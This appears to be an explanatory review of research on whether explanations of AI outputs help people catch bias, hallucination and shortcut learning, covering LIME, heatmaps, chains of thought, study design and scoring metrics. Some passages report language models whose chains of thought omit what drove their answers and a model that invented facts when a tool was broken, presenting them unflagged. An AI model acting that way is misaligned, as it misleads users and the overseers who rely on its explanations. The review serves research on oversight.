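# Whether explanations help people detect bias, hallucination and brittleness in AI systems

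## Kinds of explanation and the failures they are meant to expose

Neural networks and other machine-learning models turn an input into an output through a long series of calculations that no person can follow. An explanation is any account, true or false, of why a model gave a particular output. It may be a heatmap laid over a photograph, a list of influential words, a paragraph of reasons or a description of the numbers inside the model. One of the oldest reasons for wanting explanations is to catch failures, because if a model's output rests on bad grounds, someone who can see those grounds should notice.

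*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) is the best-known test of whether explanations help people spot a classifier that has learned the wrong thing. The researchers deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs hand-picked so that all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were a husky on snow and a wolf without any. Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible factor. The students then saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME,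 the method introduced in the paper, which showed only the parts of the image that had contributed most to each prediction. After seeing these, 3 students trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow.

The study had no control group. The same students answered the same questions twice, and some might have noticed the snow on a second look without the explanations. That probably does not account for 13 extra people, but this design cannot separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of a second look.

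Similar hopes appear in AI policy. *Beyond XAI* (2023) cites a survey in which 26 of the 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability also address fairness, but it adds that numerous critics think many explainability techniques lack what is needed to detect bias. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), people on the receiving end of decisions described explanations as a way to find errors and to expose discrimination in the screening of job applications. One participant in the United States said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal."

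### What an explanation can consist of

LIME produces feature attributions, which score each part of the input (a patch of an image, a word, a column in a table) by how much it counted towards the output. In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME gives "sneeze" and "headache" positive scores and "no fatigue" a negative one.

LIME explains a classifier's output for a photograph by cutting the photograph into patches, greying out random selections of them and recording the output for each altered copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum that predicts those outputs from the patches that remain. Formally, it finds the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the classifier, L measures how badly g imitates f, π makes copies close to the original count for more, and Ω penalises complexity. The patches with the largest weights become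 the explanation, which applies only to that photograph and close variants of it. Other methods compute importance scores from the model's gradients, its attention weights, or Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing credit that is the basis of the popular tool SHAP.

Scores for single words don't show how the words relate to each other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives the example of a model that checks a claim about the Rodney King riots against a piece of evidence. The highest-scoring words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A reader would learn more from the link between "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County", but showing that link requires scoring pairs of phrases.

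Heatmaps are poorly suited to showing the influence of features that have no location. As Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, the overall brightness of an image can't be traced to particular pixels. A heatmap that highlights one object also doesn't show whether its colour or its shape mattered. Concept scores are one way to address these problems. Someone names a concept, such as "snow", and the method estimates how much the output changes when the model's internal state shifts in the direction of that concept. Janizek and colleagues tested tens of thousands of English words this way, rather than only a few concepts they suspected mattered. On synthetic images, where they could measure the true effect of each feature, their scores tracked that effect for six of eight pairs of features. The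 other two pairs involved position in the image (top or bottom, left or right), which a heatmap shows directly.

A ranking of training examples lists the ones that most influenced a given prediction. For a husky labelled "wolf", the list might be full of snowy scenes. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the output, for example "with £4,000 more income, you would have got the loan".

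Language models can also write their own reasons. A model might call the riots claim true and then add that the riots took place in Los Angeles County, the most populous in the country. In a chain of thought, the model writes out steps before giving its answer. Sun notes that researchers introduced this practice mainly to make answers more accurate, and its use as an explanation was a by-product. Users may see neither the original steps nor a direct account of them. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, observe that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary of the steps. They therefore distinguish explanations that give the raw steps, the summary, a defence written after the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

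The newest kind of explanation works from a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to an output. The established sparse autoencoder splits an activation into a weighted combination of learned components, which people label afterwards. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts this with a natural language autoencoder, which replaces that combination with an English description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the model turns an activation into text, another tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone, and training rewards text that permits a close match. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 is completing a couplet, and the description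 mentions "rabbit" before the model reaches the rhyme. These descriptions can be wrong, and one attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

None of these methods guarantees that the explanation is true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output, from plausible ones, which convince the reader. Researchers had often conflated the two. A text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier will produce text that sounds sensible but may have no connection with what the classifier computed. The worst case that Jacovi and Goldberg describe is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a plausible but unfaithful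 explanation for the model's reasoning.

The danger that a plausible explanation misrepresents how a model reached its answer is greater with language models, because the explanations they give for their own answers are plausible by default. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that training on human text rewards human-sounding answers. Researchers have since found chains of thought that leave out what drove the answer.

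Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model just by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Researchers instead test faithfulness by changing the input, for instance by deleting the words that a heatmap ranks highest and checking that the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs, rather than treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because any explanation simplifies the model and will therefore depart from it on some inputs.

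An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The heatmap misdescribes the model every time, but users would do better with it because they could recognize wrong answers by the highlighted punctuation. Sun accordingly treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps a person reach some goal, as a separate quality.

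### Bias, hallucination and robustness failure

A model is biased when a trait such as gender or race (a protected feature), or something that stands in for that trait (a proxy feature), changes how the model treats people. For example, a lender might delete race from its records and still end up with a model that marks down applicants from postcodes where most residents belong to one ethnic group. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a model can meet every standard fairness criterion in its outputs and still be unfair in its reasoning. Checking outputs therefore can't settle whether a model is biased, which is a large part of the case for explanations.

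Bias can also take the form of unequal accuracy. According to Janizek and colleagues, Xu and colleagues found in 2025 that ChatGPT-4o judged skin lesions about equally well on lighter and darker skin until the researchers put worked examples in the prompt. Performance then rose for patients with darker skin and fell for those with lighter skin, and it was unclear what in the images the model was responding to.

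Hallucination is fluent output that is false or has no support in the sources. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, provoked it in a small open language model, Qwen3-8B, by giving it clerical tasks, such as checking a status or finding a citation, that were impossible because a required tool was broken. In some runs the model gave an invented status or fact without indicating that it was invented. Such output is hard to spot by reading it because, as Palod and colleagues note, it often has the same tone and fluency as a correct answer.

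A robustness failure is a wrong or changed output caused by a change in the input or setting that should not matter. Many begin with a shortcut, or spurious correlation, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. Snow was one example, and hospitals supply more serious ones. Collapsed lungs are often treated with a chest drain, so a model can score well by finding the drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier model that scored 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing. The paper reports a much smaller gap for MedCLIP, a more recent model, which scored 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

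A model's reliance on shortcuts becomes apparent when the data change. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to separate posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it scored 94 per cent on held-out posts from the same collection. It relied on words in the message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared almost only in the atheism class. It scored 57.3 per cent on web pages about the same two subjects.

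Irrelevant edits can have a similar effect. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reproduces a 2023 example in which a language model had to work out Jessica's age, given that she is six years older than Claire and that Claire will be 20 in two years. The model solved the problem but failed when the researchers added a sentence about the age of Claire's father. Leading models have since become much steadier. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) records average performance losses of 3 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro across 13 ways of transforming the text of mathematics problems. The losses were far larger for open-weight models.

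### Who reads the explanation

The person affected by a decision sees only their own case and usually has no technical training. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) gives the example of a lay applicant who is refused a loan and receives a table of SHAP scores as the reason. The table is called an explanation but does not explain the refusal to the applicant.

A person who makes decisions with AI advice, such as a doctor or a judge, knows the subject and can overrule the model one case at a time. But a doctor may follow bad advice because the explanation matches their own understanding of the illness, even though the model's advice has a different basis.

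A developer or auditor can run thousands of inputs, compare results across groups, and sometimes inspect the model's internals. Testing at this scale matters most for bias, because unequal treatment of groups may appear only across many decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight along similar lines: operators correct single outputs, developers monitor aggregate behaviour and retrain the system, and compliance officers enforce the rules. The auditor may also be another language model.

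### What has to hold for an explanation to expose a failure

An explanation helps only if four conditions hold together. It has to reflect the model and show the defect in a form that a person can see, and the reader has to recognise the defect and act on it. If each condition held in 80 per cent of cases, independently of the rest, all four would hold in about 41 per cent. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar chain for human oversight in general, in which information has to be available and the overseer has to detect it, interpret it correctly and have a feasible way to intervene at the time. They do not list faithfulness to the model separately, but it needs to be a separate condition for explanations because the information they present can be clearly visible and still be false.

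An unfaithful explanation can hide a defect or invent one. An explanation of the lender's model might list reasons about income and debt but leave out the model's use of postcodes. In its inventors' own tests on simple text classifiers, LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of the words already known to be important. Explanations of a deep network can rarely be checked this way unless someone has planted the defect. The punctuation heatmap is a limited exception, which could alert a reader that an answer was wrong but could never show why.

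Whether an explanation reveals a defect depends on whether its type suits that defect. LIME can show that a model relies on snow, because snow covers whole patches of a photograph. It can't show that a model labels pictures "retro" because of their sepia tone, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, since the tone is in every patch. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a text tag, a stripe pattern and a blurred background in their training images. Knowing what to look for, they could find the tag and the stripes in several kinds of explanation, but the blur much less reliably. The reader also needs to look at a suitable image, because one without the tag may produce an ordinary heatmap.

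Readers need relevant knowledge to recognize a flaw in an explanation. Anyone can see that a patient's ID number doesn't belong in a list of medical reasons. A highlighted chest drain looks medically relevant to a layperson, but a suspicious radiologist would see it as a shortcut. A postcode means little to someone who doesn't know who lives there. Adebayo and colleagues concede that determining whether a signal is spurious takes domain expertise. In their user study, participants who were not told what to look for could not detect the model's reliance on a spurious signal with any of the explanation methods.

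People's ability to act on a failure they notice depends partly on their role. A rejected applicant can appeal, and a clinician can override one reading, but the model will repeat the mistake on the next patient until somebody retrains it. Gaube and colleagues list authority, skill and willingness among the things an overseer needs, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites a related set: causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Employers can undermine much of this with productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. The wolf experiment did not test whether people would act, because Ribeiro and colleagues asked the students whether they trusted the classifier and gave them nothing to decide.

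## How to test whether an explanation helps someone find a failure

Researchers rarely test explanation methods on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI, of which 128 included a human study. Even a human study may not show whether the explanations helped anyone. The wolf experiment, for example, had no control group. Researchers designing a study have to decide how to determine which outputs are wrong, what the comparison group will see, what to tell participants about possible failures, and how to score the answers.

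### Knowing which outputs are wrong

The surest way to know that a model has a defect is to put it there, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with the snow. But a planted defect may be simpler or stronger than one that arises by accident. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues note in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026) that success at uncovering behaviours planted by narrow training may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

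Researchers can also make up a model's outputs instead of running a real model. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) showed people cloudy images containing ten letter-like shapes and asked whether any of them was a perfect T. A blue box marked the T that a machine-learning model had supposedly found, but the researchers had placed the boxes themselves. They did this because the images a real model gets wrong may differ systematically from the ones it gets right. If the images it gets wrong are also harder for people, researchers can't tell whether participants missed an error because they followed the model or because the image was difficult. The drawback is that invented errors may not resemble a real model's mistakes, and invented explanations can't be used to measure how well a real explanation method works.

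A third option is to keep a real model's outputs and choose which ones to show. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) used puzzles in which people work out the missing panel of a visual pattern. They selected ten puzzles for each group, six that the AI had answered correctly and four that it had answered incorrectly. The errors were real, but users of that AI would not normally see a 40% error rate. Random sampling keeps the natural error rate but shows each participant fewer errors.

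Participants must not be able to find the errors too easily on their own, or the explanation can't improve their performance much. Palod and colleagues therefore recruited high-school graduates and gave them problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. This design isolates the effect of the explanation well, but it is less informative about professionals such as radiologists or accountants, who can partly check an answer without an explanation.

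### What the comparison group sees

People often do better when they see a model's prediction, with or without an explanation, so the comparison group has to see the same prediction without the explanation. In their first experiment, Cohen and colleagues had 27 people answer each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation as well. Accuracy went from 37.0% to 49.8% and then to 48.8%. If we compared only the first and last figures, we would wrongly attribute a gain of almost 12 percentage points to the explanations, when it came entirely from the prediction. Average confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after the prediction (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

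In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues separated the same effects by using different people for each condition. The 300 participants judged either whether someone had a high income or whether a defendant would reoffend. A third had no AI help, a third saw a prediction, and a third saw a prediction with an explanation in the form of a short rule. On the income task, both groups with AI help did better than the group without it, but adding an explanation to the prediction made no statistically significant difference. On the reoffending task, none of the groups differed significantly.

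Even a prediction-only group may not match the explanation groups perfectly. In a later puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the written explanations accompanied answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the heatmaps accompanied answers from a different model, and the prediction-only group saw a mixture of both. Every group faced the same number of errors, but the errors themselves differed, and some wrong answers may have been more tempting than others.

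Some experiments add a placebo explanation to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having one at all. For example, *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports accuracy of 45.0% without explanations, 47.9% with real ones and 45.8% with placebos, differences small enough to be due to chance. The judges were language models, so these figures are weak evidence about people, but the same control would work in a human study.

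### Whether to tell people what to look for

An explanation might help someone confirm a defect they already suspect but not notice one they don't. Most users of a deployed system, like the unwarned participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study, don't suspect a defect. A test whose instructions name the possible defect can therefore make an explanation look more useful than it would be in practice. Even asking "Is this answer correct?" after every output is a mild warning, because it prompts a check that a busy user might skip.

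If only the group with explanations is warned about AI errors, a study can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the warning. Small changes in the warning's wording can also matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked students to diagnose a fictitious disease from images of tissue, with advice from a biased AI. Students who were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed its bad advice less than students who were told that it was right 80% of the time. In a third experiment, students who received a general warning about AI errors still made more mistakes than students who worked without the AI.

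More specific instructions can help people find some kinds of failure more than others. When Matzen and colleagues asked people to take special care over images without a T, they got better at finding Ts that the supposed model had missed. Changing the emphasis did little to help them notice boxes around the wrong letter.

A visible mistake can also act as a warning. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw an AI agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. They fixed 12 of 24 of these when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The numbers are tiny, but they are a good reason to use the same order of errors in every group or to randomise it.

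### Scoring the answers

The simplest score is the share of all judgements that are correct. It combines two different abilities, accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones, so researchers also need measures that keep them apart:

- **Human accuracy when the model is right** = correct human answers on right outputs ÷ all right outputs.
- **Human accuracy when the model is wrong** = correct human answers on wrong outputs ÷ all wrong outputs.
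- **Error recovery rate** = wrong outputs that people reject and replace with the right answer ÷ all wrong outputs.
- **False-alarm rate** = right outputs that people reject ÷ all right outputs.
- **False trust** = wrong outputs that people accept ÷ all outputs that people accept.

If participants give their own final answer, error recovery is the same as human accuracy when the model is wrong. If they only judge the output correct or incorrect, rejecting a wrong output counts as correct, and the study doesn't measure whether they could have given the right answer. The difference matters when a question has several options, because someone may spot the model's error and then choose another wrong answer.

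Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right. Without explanations, people accept 80% of the right answers and reject 50% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90% of the right answers and reject 35% of the wrong ones.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 70) | 56 | 63 |
| Right answers rejected (false alarms) | 14 | 7 |
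| Wrong answers rejected (of 30) | 15 | 10.5 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 15 | 19.5 |
| Correct judgements (of 100) | 71 | 73.5 |
| False trust | 15 ÷ 71 = 21.1% | 19.5 ÷ 82.5 = 23.6% |

Overall accuracy has risen by 2.5 points, but people catch fewer errors, and a larger share of the answers they accept is wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a similar result. With one kind of AI assistance, overall human accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but accuracy on items the model got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

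The result in the invented example also depends on the model's accuracy. With the same acceptance and rejection rates, the explanations would raise overall accuracy for any model that is right more than 60% of the time and lower it for any model that is right less often. For a model that is right 95% of the time, overall accuracy would rise from 78.5% to about 87%, even though people would catch fewer of its errors. False trust also depends on the model's error rate, so it can be compared only between groups that face the same rate. People can also keep false trust low by accepting almost nothing.

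Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, offers a way to separate better judgement from a greater readiness to accept. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people checking AI-assisted work. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that people reject and F the false-alarm rate. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

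Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well people tell wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion, c, measures how reluctant they are to reject an output. In the invented example, sensitivity barely rises, from 0.84 to 0.90, while the criterion nearly doubles, from 0.42 to 0.83, so the explanations have mainly made people more willing to accept outputs.

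With explanations, people make 7 fewer false alarms but miss 4.5 more errors. The explanations therefore do more harm than good if a missed error is more than about 1.6 times as harmful as a false alarm. In medicine or law, that ratio could easily be far higher.

Counting only the errors people catch can also mislead, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as reviewers of restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The reviewers were always shown the evidence against a bad recommendation, and they caught at least 99% of the bad ones however much explanation they saw. But as the account they were given of the checking process grew more detailed, the share of good recommendations that the most affected model rejected rose from 58% to 96%.

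Someone who agrees with an AI's wrong answer may have made the same mistake independently. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore records each person's own answer first and looks only at cases where it differs from the AI's. Overreliance is then the share of the AI's wrong answers that people switch to. However, asking for a first answer may itself change behaviour. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people performed best when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the system's recommendation.

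### Predicting what the model will do

All these scores require someone to know which outputs are wrong. Counterfactual simulatability avoids this by judging an explanation on whether it helps a reader predict what the model will do when the input changes. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example of a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

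An explanation can be scored on its precision and its generality. Precision is the share of new questions on which the reader correctly predicts the model's answer, counting only questions for which the explanation implies an answer. Generality is one minus the average similarity between pairs of those questions, so an explanation scores higher if it applies to a wider variety of cases. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork", though either could be wrong about how the model behaves.

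On yes-or-no questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of roughly 80%. To check that the measure would score a bad explanation lower, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. People's ratings of how plausible the explanations were had almost no correlation with precision (0.012), so picking the most plausible explanation would teach a reader no more about the model's behaviour than picking one at random.

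High precision doesn't prove that the explanation helped, because a reader might have predicted the answer anyway. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has an observer P make two predictions:

ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′)

ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

The observer predicts the model's answer to an edited input x′ twice, first after seeing the original input x and the model's answer y, and then after also seeing the explanation e. The useful measure is how much more often the second prediction is right than the first. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same two phases with both people and language models as observers.

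Asking people to predict a model's output can expose a shortcut. Someone who correctly predicts that the husky classifier will output "wolf" when there is snow in the picture has understood what is wrong with it. But someone who can predict a lender's rejections by postcode may still see nothing wrong with them. The prediction task also makes people study the explanation, which they may not bother to do when they are simply trying to make a decision.

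### Why trust ratings and proxy tasks are not enough

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether this difference in attention matters. They showed people 24 plates of food and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, explained its answers by either listing the main ingredients it had supposedly recognised or showing four other plates it classed as similar. In one case it mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. A careful participant could notice this error by comparing the photographs.

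In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision, a proxy task that stands in for real use of the system. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, but they trusted the AI more when it showed example plates, and 62% said they would prefer to use that version.

In the second experiment, 102 people made the decision about fat themselves, and the preference reversed. Those who saw both kinds of explanation trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients (3.68 out of 5) than when it showed example plates (3.44), and 63% preferred the ingredients. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with ingredients and 63% of the time with example plates. A designer who relied on the ratings would have chosen ingredients, even though people caught fewer of the AI's errors with them. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main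 results.

The researchers suspect that attention accounts for the reversal, since predicting the AI's decision requires studying the explanation. Eleven people who did the decision task while thinking aloud gave some support to this idea, though they were too few to settle it. Eight of them preferred the example plates, as people in the prediction task had, perhaps because having to talk about the explanations made them look more closely.

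Trust ratings sometimes agree with how well people detect errors. When Cohen and colleagues used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, the group with explanations from a language model gave the highest trust ratings and also had the highest error recovery rate, at 47.5%. But researchers can only find out whether ratings and detection agree by measuring detection, and then they no longer need the ratings as a substitute.

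### Sample sizes, error rates and participants

Many studies are too small to detect the effects they test for. In the invented example, explanations cut the share of wrong answers that people reject from 50% to 35%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 170 judgements of wrong answers in each group. It needs more if each person makes several judgements, because those judgements aren't independent. Palod and colleagues had 25 people per group, each judging four wrong answers, which makes 100. Cohen and colleagues had 80 per group. In their puzzle experiment, the error recovery rate was 16.2% with written explanations and 37.5% when people saw the AI's probabilities instead, but the differences between groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

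Small numbers of errors also make individual scores unreliable. Someone who sees four wrong answers and rejects all of them has a detection rate of 100%, which makes d′ infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding a half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors, which turns 4 out of 4 into 4.5 out of 5, or 90%.

Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies and found that 88.2% did not justify their sample size. In 68.2%, the conclusions extended to people or users in general, and studies with broader conclusions did not have larger samples.

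Researchers tend to use unusually bad models because they need enough errors to study. At a 5% error rate, getting 170 judgements of wrong answers would require 3,400 judgements per group, compared with 340 if half the answers were wrong. Palod and colleagues also point out that when a model is nearly perfect, people who accept everything are usually right, so every kind of explanation seems to work.

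But people are less likely to notice errors when they are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images, and they missed a smaller share as the cells became more common. They knew the proportions in advance, so simple surprise can't explain the result. Matzen and colleagues varied the accuracy of a supposed AI from 50% to 95% and found the same tendency, with people less likely to notice its errors when its accuracy was very high.

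Frequent errors also make people warier of the system. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 577 people, who used the AI less after seeing more errors. The error rate was set at 10%, 30% or 50%. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports that trust was much lower at an error rate of 30% than at 3%, with no further drop at 60%. A study where half the answers are wrong therefore probably overestimates how often people would detect errors in a system that is wrong once in fifty times. The explanations could have a larger or smaller effect at that lower error rate, and finding out requires varying the error rate and the explanations in the same experiment.

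Most participants in the experiments above were students or paid online workers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) warns that online workers often want to finish quickly and may interact with a system less than its real users would. In the first experiment by Matzen and colleagues, 21 of 57 workers answered at random. The researchers added checks to exclude such workers, because random answers would make any explanation look useless. Paying for correct answers helps, but Palod and colleagues paid a flat bonus for each correct judgement, which rewards overall accuracy and treats a missed error as no worse than a false alarm.

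Professionals don't necessarily respond to explanations differently from laypeople. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) describes an experiment in which experts and online workers did the same factory inspection task. Explanations improved balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to defective and sound products, by 7.7 points for the experts and 6.3 for the online workers. But inspecting a product for visible damage may be unusually easy for a layperson to learn.

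Expertise does not guarantee that people will resist bad advice either. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

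## Finding shortcuts and brittleness in image, audio and medical classifiers

In the wolf experiment, 25 of the 27 students mentioned snow, the model's shortcut, after seeing LIME's explanations. In several later studies, people who were given explanations of faulty models struggled to identify the faults. Adebayo and colleagues tested one possible reason for the difference: explanations may only help people find a shortcut they already have in mind. They describe an engineer who receives a model that grades knee arthritis from X-rays, shortly before a hospital starts using it. She hasn't been told that the model relies on a hospital tag in the images.

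### Planted tags, stripes and blurs

The researchers used three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and telling ten breeds of dog apart. They added a signal to the training images of a single class. The signal was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. In the hand X-rays, the chosen class was children just before puberty, so a model could identify that class from the signal instead of the bones.

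A model trained on such images might still learn about bones. To check what each model relied on, the researchers computed a spurious score for the class j that carried the signal:

score = P(model predicts j once the signal is added | model did not predict j before)

A score of 0.9 means that if you paste the tag onto X-rays the model had put in other classes, it switches to "pre-puberty" nine times in ten. Models that scored above 0.85 counted as spurious, and those that scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals counted as normal. This counterfactual test doesn't require explanations of the model's decisions. Anyone who already suspects the tag can run it, so explanations would be most valuable for finding shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

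With both kinds of model available, the researchers compared their explanations in three ways:

- **Detection of a known signal** = similarity between the spurious model's explanation of an image with the signal and a map that marks only the signal. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern** = similarity between the spurious model's and the normal model's explanations of an image without the signal. This imitates a reader who doesn't know about the signal and looks at ordinary images. A high value is bad, because the defective model then looks like a sound one.
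- **False alarm** = similarity between the two models' explanations of an image with the signal. A high value is bad, because the sound model then looks like a defective one.

For heatmaps, similarity means the structural similarity index, a standard measure of how alike two pictures look. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They tested four kinds of heatmap, all based on how strongly the output responds to small changes in each pixel. These were their results for the hand X-rays:

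| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: detection when known | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur: detection when known | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

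The heatmaps picked out the tag fairly well and the blur hardly at all. Across the three tasks, detection ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag and from 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur. Guided Backprop marked the tag best but also gave the most false alarms.

The heatmaps also tended to highlight the tag when the model was ignoring it. The researchers compared the normal models' heatmaps of tagged images with the map that marks only the tag, and the similarity ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient heatmap matched the tag slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71), so a reader could not tell from a highlighted tag in those heatmaps whether the model used it.

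The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that heatmaps of ordinary images give no warning of an unknown tag. Yet for three of the four methods, the similarity is weak on the paper's own scale, so the two models' heatmaps did differ. Two normal models' heatmaps might differ just as much, though, and the table doesn't include that comparison. The engineer also has only one model, with no normal model to compare it with.

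The researchers tested two other types of explanation. One was concept scores, which they computed with TCAV, an established method in which the user supplies example images of each concept. When they supplied the tag or the stripes as a concept, the scores showed that the model relied on it, but the scores missed the model's reliance on the blur even when the blur was supplied. If the user tested only the concepts a radiologist would think of, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the scores for the spurious and normal models were statistically indistinguishable.

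Rankings of influential training images could mislead. For a tagged X-ray, the top images in a spurious model's ranking tended to have tags too, which helps a reader who is looking for tags. But a common check on such rankings is whether the top images share the class of the image in question. The spurious models looked better than the normal ones on this check because all the tagged training images belonged to the same class.

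### What 200 people made of the explanations

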